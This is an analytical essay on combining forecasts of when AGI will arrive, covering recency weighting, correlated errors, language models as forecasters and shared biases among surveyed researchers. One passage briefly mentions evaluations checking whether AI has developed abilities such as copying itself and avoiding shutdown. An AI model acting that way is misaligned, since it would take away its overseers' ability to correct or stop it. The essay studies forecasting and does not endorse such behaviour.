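Forecasts can be weighted by recency without a track record, and doing so lowered the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.016 on the Metaculus questions. Older forecasts don't reflect recent news. For example, forecasts on MATH made before Minerva came out didn't account for it. Baron and colleagues multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day of age, so a week-old forecast counted for only 3% as much as a new one. That rate may suit questions that stay open for two months, but it would discard nearly all the forecasts in a quarterly survey about AGI.

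Weighting forecasters by how often they revise is partly another way to favour recent forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised often were more accurate, but this difference between individuals doesn't show how much an aggregate would gain from giving them more weight.

Metaculus also published its own aggregate, which gave more weight to users with good records. It scored 0.111 on the 774 questions it covered, while the geometric mean of odds with recency weights scored 0.116 on all 899. But the formula was proprietary and the sets of questions differed, so we can't tell how much of the small gain came from track records. Baron and colleagues found that weighting people by how they rated their own expertise also helped, with no weight given to those with the lowest ratings.

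Weighting forecasters by their track records is risky when the records are short. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with variances of 1 and 2. With equal weights, their average has an error variance of 0.75. The ideal weights of two-thirds and one-third lower it to 0.67, but giving two-thirds to the worse forecaster raises it to 1. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so these weights reduce the expected error variance only if the reader is more than 75% sure which forecaster is better.

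Track records on AI questions rarely show with much confidence which forecasters deserve more weight. In the section on scoring rules, 384 questions with slightly correlated results carried only as much information as 19 independent ones. With 19 independent questions, a forecaster whose expected score is better by 0.02 will have the better record only about two times in three. Someone who sets the weights after a year of fast progress will mostly favour the forecasters who expected it.

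There are too few independent AI results to estimate the exponent for extremizing, and an exponent estimated from geopolitical forecasts may not fit. Equal weights and a preference for recent forecasts don't depend on past outcomes, so they are a sensible default for AI timelines.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Any average will side with the majority, even when a well-informed minority is right. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a remedy. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The organizer then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

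Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They expect others to agree, and those who know that it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg then turns out to be more popular than predicted, so the method picks it even if most people were wrong. On questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the price of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

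In the earlier truth serum example, the method picks "yes" to AGI by 2040, because 40% of people gave that answer and, on average, they predicted that only 26% would. Like the truth serum, it can't show whether the minority knows more or shares a mistake. Nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive, whereas some people already know the capital of Pennsylvania.

### How shared errors limit a crowd

Averaging removes errors that differ between forecasters and leaves the errors that they share. Suppose n people each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum includes n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

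σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m, where m is their number. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The table shows how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

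If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 100 forecasters provide about as much information as three independent ones, and recruiting another thousand would hardly help. This correlation is different from how closely their forecasts agree, since people who agree may all be right. Nobody can observe the errors before the outcome is known, so the correlation for AGI forecasts is a guess.

The formula also shows how much a panelist with independent errors can add. Suppose a newcomer joins the 100 forecasters, with errors as large as theirs but unrelated to them. If all 101 forecasts count equally, the newcomer barely changes the result, and the group is still worth 3.3 independent forecasters. Giving the newcomer's forecast a weight of 23% would raise that to about 4.3. When errors are correlated, averaging first within groups of like-minded forecasters and then across the groups can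 therefore work better than counting every forecast equally.

Satopää and colleagues derive a formula for extremizing that contains the same expression, with r replaced by the proportion of information that two forecasters share. If they share all their information, the expression equals 1 and the formula leaves the average unchanged.

### Adding AI systems to the crowd

Language models could be useful additions to a crowd because they are cheap to run and can answer thousands of questions. They have also become much better at forecasting. In late 2025, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cited a public tournament in which expert human forecasters clearly beat AI systems. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. The best, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17, compared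 with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

On the 54 questions that matched a market on Polymarket, six of the eight models did about as well as the market price when they could search for news, including three that did slightly better. Without search, all eight did worse than the market. Fifty-four questions are too few to show whether any model is really better than the market.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a much larger gap, with the average of several models scoring about twice as badly as market prices. It explains that an earlier study had found a crowd of models level with a human crowd because those people answered separately and had no particular stake in being right, while traders in a market keep reacting to one another. Whether AI matches human forecasters therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

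For a crowd, it matters more whether AI systems make different mistakes, and many make similar ones. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, tested five models on 113 questions and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. On a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 from the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other could take its place.

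This is what the formula for correlated errors predicts. But the team was chosen and scored on the same 113 questions, and the differences are reported without error margins, so the result is better evidence for mixing models than for using Grok in particular.

There is less evidence on how AI errors compare with people's. In tests by its developers in 2025, the AI system AIA Forecaster did worse than liquid prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with market prices beat the prices alone. This happens when a weaker forecaster's mistakes are partly different from the market's. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people more accurate even when the assistant was told to be overconfident.

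Combining forecasts can also make them less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which the best model did better alone than when combined with the best human, and better than every larger group of models or people. This is consistent with the identity at the start of this section, which guarantees only that an average will beat the average member. But organizers don't know who the best member is until the results are in.

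AI systems and people also make some of the same mistakes, because they read the same news. Wang and colleagues describe a film whose opening weekend earned less than every published forecast. The models found those forecasts and followed them. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models, with or without search, did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

Tests on past questions can exaggerate how good AI forecasters are. Researchers use these tests because they give results at once, but the system must not see anything published after the date of the question. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limiting the results to pages from before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently. The institute became famous only during the pandemic, so the search engine had probably used later information to rank old pages. The questions can also reveal their answers.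 In one set that researchers wrote from news reports after the event, even a weak classifier could answer over 80% of the questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by searching both an archive of pages saved before July and the web, and having another model screen the web results for later information. The screening removed 16% of about 303,000 pages. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from searching, which suggests leaks explain little of it. They acknowledge that some of their questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

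A model may also copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that people on the prediction site Manifold had been betting on AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and explaining their reasons, since May 2023. A model that repeats their probability can match the crowd's accuracy without adding any information. The risk is greater for AGI forecasts, since published timelines are widely available and there are no outcomes to show whether a model has improved on them. Adding ten models to a panel of human experts may mostly count the same experts again.

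## Whether forecasters share the same biases

A hundred forecasters whose errors are correlated may be worth only a few independent ones, and nobody can measure that correlation before AGI arrives. Readers can still look for reasons why forecasters might all be wrong in the same direction. There are four main candidates, and different evidence would reveal each:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would reveal it |
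|---|---|
| Selection into the field | People already held unusual dates before they joined |
| Social influence | Forecasts move towards those of colleagues without any new information |
| Professional or financial interest | Dates vary with what forecasters stand to gain, among people who know the same things |
| Reliance on the same data | Many forecasts move together when one source changes |

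One person can be subject to all four. Someone who expects AGI soon may join an AI company for that reason, spend every day with colleagues who agree, own shares in the company and read the same charts as everyone else there.

### Where researchers went to university

In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, one of the largest differences in forecasts was by where respondents had been undergraduates, which has no obvious connection with knowledge of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The medians for China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were 28 and 76 years.

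Respondents' seniority and number of citations made no detectable difference to their forecasts. After adjusting for seniority, citations, gender and question wording, the North American group still expected to wait nearly three times as long as the Asian group. All the respondents had published at the same two conferences, so they had presumably seen much of the same research. Something other than evidence about AI probably explains much of the gap.

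General optimism about technology doesn't fully explain the gap between the Asian and North American groups, because its size varied a lot between questions. Their median dates for automating truck driving were less than half a year apart, but for retail sales the Asian group said 10 years and the North American group 20. For automating the work of AI researchers, Europeans gave the earliest date, 80 years away, compared with 109 for the Asian group and 124 for the North American group.

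Later surveys found a gap in the same direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported that in a 2019 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. But when the analysis also included features of the survey, only the wording of the question remained statistically significant. The regional gap may have shrunk, or the sample of fewer than 300 respondents may have been too small to detect it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, again found earlier dates among researchers who had studied in Asia. The direction of the gap therefore looks fairly reliable, but its size in 2016 may have been exceptional.

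The combined forecast in 2023 was 2047, almost the same as the Asian group's forecast in 2016. This suggests that many other researchers had moved towards that group's view, unless the mix of respondents had changed. It doesn't show that the Asian group was right, since 2047 is also just a forecast.

Even a small change in who responds can change the date a survey produces. Zhang and colleagues invited all the 2016 respondents to answer again in 2019. Of those who did, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. The 49 returning researchers whose two sets of answers could be matched had given a combined date of 2062 in 2016, four years later than the date for everyone surveyed that year. Comparing their new answers with everyone's old ones would therefore have exaggerated any move to later dates. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by comparing each person's two answers.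 The group's combined date moved to 2076, but a change that large could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

### Who studies AGI, and who answers surveys about it

People who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to spend their careers on it, so specialists in AGI may expect it earlier than other researchers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Participants in a conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance, while a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 2050.

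This is only weak evidence of selection. The groups' mean dates were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072, and opinions within each group varied by far more than ten years. Only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers answered.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh suspected that experts who didn't specialize in AGI would be more cautious than those who did, and surveyed a much larger number of them. Grace and colleagues report that his AI experts gave a median date of 2061 and his roboticists 2065. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the non-experts gave 2039. So AI research as a whole didn't seem to select for people who expected early dates at the time. If anything, knowing the field made people more cautious. Walsh also cites a survey of fellows of the main American AI association, in which 92.5% of those who answered thought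 superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive.

The AI Digest survey for 2025 drew mostly junior people with short timelines. Epoch AI reports that three-quarters of them saw a more than 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance at about 5%. The AI Digest survey was also selective in its questions. Epoch AI says it helps to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, and about half of it concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research.

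The respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. This suggests that their shorter timelines didn't badly distort their forecasts for the coming year. But the second group included few sceptics. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the second group expected it by 2040. Any bias common to readers of AI Digest would have affected both groups, so comparing their scores couldn't reveal it. Detecting it would require people from outside that community to answer the same questions.

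It is also hard to tell whether thinking about a subject changes people's views or their views lead them to think about it. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of human extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that worried people may think about the subject more.

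It also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another of its tables gives a median of 5% for both groups. If these are the same groups, at least one of the tables must be wrong, so the 71% is weak evidence.

### Whether discussion harms a crowd

Two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether people should see one another's estimates. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland five times in a row. Some saw no one else's answers, some saw their group's average, and some saw every answer. When students saw the average or the individual answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their combined estimate didn't become reliably more accurate.

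In 2017, Joshua Becker and colleagues ran a larger experiment online, in groups of 40. Each person made an estimate, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and could then revise their own. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When one person was connected to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

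Discussion can leave a group's average estimate unchanged or improve it. Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 100, 200 and 600, and the true value is 200. Their average is 300. If each moves halfway to the average, their estimates become 200, 250 and 450. The average is still 300, but they now disagree much less and may feel more certain. If the person who said 200 keeps that estimate while the others move, the average falls to 283, which is closer to the truth. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate people tended to revise less.

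This would probably not help with AGI. People who know a fact often know that they know it, so they have good reason to hold firm. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the date of AGI, so forecasters who hold firm may simply be stubborn. Public debate about timelines is also closer to the experiment with one well-connected person, because a few scenarios and charts reach almost everyone. In both experiments, people's answers became more alike after they saw other people's. Agreement among forecasters who have talked to one another is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among forecasters who haven't, even if talking didn't make their average less accurate.

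Eli Lifland's account of his own forecasts, published by the AI Futures Project, shows how hard it is for forecasters to judge how much the people around them influence their views. In 2021 he gave less weight to short timelines because he thought people who go into AI and AI safety are selected for believing in them. But he attributes his move to a 2035 median in mid-2024 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

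That could mean his friends had good arguments or that he was conforming, and he doesn't remember enough to say which. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, when their medians for AGI were eleven years apart. By the time they published it, the gap was three years, partly because Kokotajlo had moved his date later, mainly in response to Lifland's argument about benchmarks and real work. A revision is easier to trust when the forecaster states the argument for it, because other people can then examine that argument.

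### Jobs and money

Leaders of AI companies have an interest in predicting early dates for AGI, which help them attract investors and staff. Sarma and colleagues count some of them among the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. Even so, Todd found that company leaders had overestimated recent progress only slightly.

There is much less evidence about ordinary employees. In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and academia both gave a median 5% chance of human extinction from AI. Industry researchers gave a median 30% chance that HLMI would be good on balance, compared with 25% for academics. These answers concern the effects of AI, not its timing, and "industry" includes many companies that aren't trying to build AGI. The claim that laboratory staff forecast early dates is therefore based mainly on what their leaders and a few well-known employees have said.

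Even if AI lab employees do expect AGI sooner than other researchers, their jobs may not be the cause. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and it was 2027 by the end of that year. Most of the difference between his forecast and a typical researcher's therefore existed before he took the job. The later two-year change might reflect inside knowledge, the influence of colleagues or public progress in AI that year. In February 2024 he said he expected to need his money within about three years, because that was roughly when AGI would become more likely than not. If he planned his finances around his forecast, he probably believed it, but he could still have been biased.

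Financial interest in selling AI can't explain why the AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates for AGI while calling for a slowdown. But its members, like many people who work on AI safety, have a professional interest in early dates, because their work would seem less urgent if AGI were fifty years away. Researchers whose careers depend on methods that language models may replace have an interest in concluding that AGI is far off.

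Conflicts of interest can also affect forecasters who have none themselves, through the data they use. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The arrangement matters even if no one cheated, because forecasters with no stake in OpenAI had to rely on a score that OpenAI had measured on a test it had funded.

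Insiders can have wrong impressions even without a financial motive. In METR's experiment, AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, but the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If most people who use AI overestimate its help, surveying more of them will repeat the error. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so its figures may not apply to current systems, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements to testimony about how much AI speeds up research.

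### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

The Maes-Garreau claim is that people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, and Joel Garreau, a journalist. Like concerns about financial interest, the claim reflects a suspicion that people believe what they would like to be true.

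The strict form of the claim is that predictors choose a date shortly before their own expected death. Armstrong and Sotala found that 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. That is about what chance would produce, since 20% would have fallen in that range if the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years that included each predictor's expected death.

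A looser version of the claim is that people place AGI somewhere within their lifetimes. This is often true but not very informative. A 35-year-old can expect to live about another 45 years, so any forecast shorter than that fits the claim, including an accurate one. A better test is whether older researchers forecast earlier dates than younger ones, as they should if wanting to live to see AGI biases their forecasts.

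Wanting to live to see AGI doesn't seem to explain much about researchers' forecasts. Data on age is hard to find in the surveys, but seniority is a reasonable substitute. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues measured seniority in years since the start of a researcher's PhD and found that it didn't predict dates for HLMI. The 2023 survey found no significant effect of time in the field. Both surveys mostly reached fairly young researchers, so they might have missed a difference that appears only near retirement. The 2016 respondents had started their PhDs less than nine years earlier on average, which suggests a typical age in the early thirties. At that age, someone who shared the North American group's forecast of 74 years would expect to be over 100 when HLMI arrived.

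### A shared source of measurements

Forecasters who work independently can make the same mistake if they use the same data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence available by 12 August 2026. He had planned to forecast AI milestones, but concluded that the data couldn't support the analysis without strong assumptions. He collected results for 62 AI systems, plus a few experiments and other estimates. METR's time horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%).

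To measure this concentration, he squared each source's share of the measurements and added the squares, which gave 0.542. Dividing 1 by that figure gives about 1.85, so the record was as concentrated as if it had come from fewer than two equally large sources, though it included at least 16.

The 73% probably overstates METR's dominance. METR had measured 26 of the systems, each at both 50% and 80% success, which would account for its 52 measurements. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%. Costa chose the systems partly because he wanted to study time horizons, so he was bound to find many of them. He is the only author, the paper is a preprint, and he says the sample isn't a census. The audit covers published evidence, not what forecasters use. Still, the AI Futures Project has based models on METR's time horizons and LEAP has asked its panel to forecast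 them, so METR's errors could affect both.

Costa's comparison of two versions of METR's measurements shows how this could happen. On seven systems measured both ways, a doubling of the time horizon on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so AI would appear to improve about 20% faster on the new scale. Forecasters who think time horizons must double a fixed number of times before AGI arrives would all shorten a six-year wait to five at the same time, even though AI itself had not changed. Seven systems are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Costa's range runs from almost no difference to about twice the 20% estimate.

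Forecasts based on computing power rely on even less data. Only seven systems in the audit had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. METR hadn't measured any of the 35 open systems, and companies had published too little about most of the closed ones to estimate their computing power. Forecasters who use public data to relate computing power to time horizons therefore have to start with roughly the same few systems.

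Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift to earlier dates is more credible because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. They call these methods independent, but they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This warning weakens the claim of independence, since a researcher answering a survey, a Metaculus user and someone building a model may all be reacting to the same METR chart.

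Shared sources can also spread mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts explained the error, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the claim ten years later. Readers who saw it in both places might easily think two studies supported it.

The outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey was a smaller error of the same kind. Averaging the answers couldn't correct it, because everyone had started from the same number.

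### What outsiders get wrong together

The clearest shared error in the resolved forecasts was underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. In the XPT, both superforecasters and domain experts made this error, and superforecasters underestimated progress more. So far, suspicion of bias has fallen mostly on people close to AI, who might overestimate progress. Most of the superforecasters had no career in AI to protect and no colleagues at AI companies to please.

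Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models could help people with biological work. The AI Digest respondents also underestimated OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, although most of them expected HLMI soon. Expecting HLMI soon evidently doesn't keep people from underestimating AI.

All four causes could affect superforecasters too. They earned their title on short-run political questions, where expecting little change usually works well. They often discuss their forecasts in teams. Someone known for cautious predictions may be embarrassed to forecast an upheaval. And in the XPT, many of them started from the same outdated idea of what AI could do.

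Superforecasters are often right to be cautious, as they were on climate technology. But when a habit that many people share fails, they all err in the same direction. If AI progress slows, the superforecasters' caution will look wise again, and people who work in AI may all turn out to have been too optimistic.

This makes it risky to correct for only one group's bias, as Lifland did with his discount in 2021. He reasonably suspected that the people with short timelines were a biased sample, but he had no measure of how biased they were, and he did not make a similar correction for everyone else's caution. The results on MATH and MMLU a year later suggest that his adjustment made his forecast worse.

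### Twenty-two people who kept disagreeing

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the 11 "concerned" participants started with a median forecast of 25% and the 11 "sceptics" with 0.10%. For eight weeks they read, wrote, talked to one another and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. At the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still more than 160-fold apart.

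The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Much of the disagreement was about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

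The participants also looked for questions, mostly due to resolve by 2030, whose answers could bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

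That figure is for one question, and the answers to several might move people further, so worldview doesn't necessarily account for the other 95%. Nobody knows how much further, because the institute didn't ask how the questions were related. The institute also points out that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, since people who agreed on everything else would disagree much less to begin with.

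There is direct evidence that worldview matters, though. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. A new benchmark score would do little to settle these differences, which probably explain a substantial part of the gap between the groups. How large a part can't be calculated from the project.

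The groups also differed in who their members knew. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in the effective altruism community. People might have joined different communities because of their worldviews, or their communities might have shaped those worldviews.

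Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is probably because people expect respected colleagues to change their minds only for good reasons. Relying on colleagues this way can be sensible for each person, but if everyone waits for everyone else, the whole group may respond slowly to evidence. If a few people then change their minds, the others may follow without examining the evidence themselves.

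### Why a biased forecaster can still be right

Finding the cause of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. The regional gap in 2016 suggests that culture or education influenced researchers' forecasts, but we can't tell from it whether 30 years or 74 was closer to the truth. People who expected AGI soon may have joined AI companies because they had understood the technology earlier than others. Employees who stand to profit from an early date may also know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do.

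A forecaster's bias changes how much a reader should learn from the forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, and an employee of an AI company then says that it will arrive by then. If the employee would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the statement is 1.5 times as likely if true, and the reader should move to 50%. If someone without the bias would say it 90% of the time when it was true but only 30% of the time when it was false, the reader should move to 67%.

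If the employee would predict AGI by 2035 whether or not it was coming, the reader has learned nothing from the prediction and should stay at 40%. Moving below 40% would make sense only if employees were less likely to make that prediction when AGI was coming by 2035 than when it wasn't. Critics who treat a company's forecast as a reason to expect a later date are mistaken unless they have evidence that this is so.

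The same calculation applies to a superforecaster who predicts that little will change. If he would have predicted this even just before a breakthrough, his forecast is not evidence for or against one.
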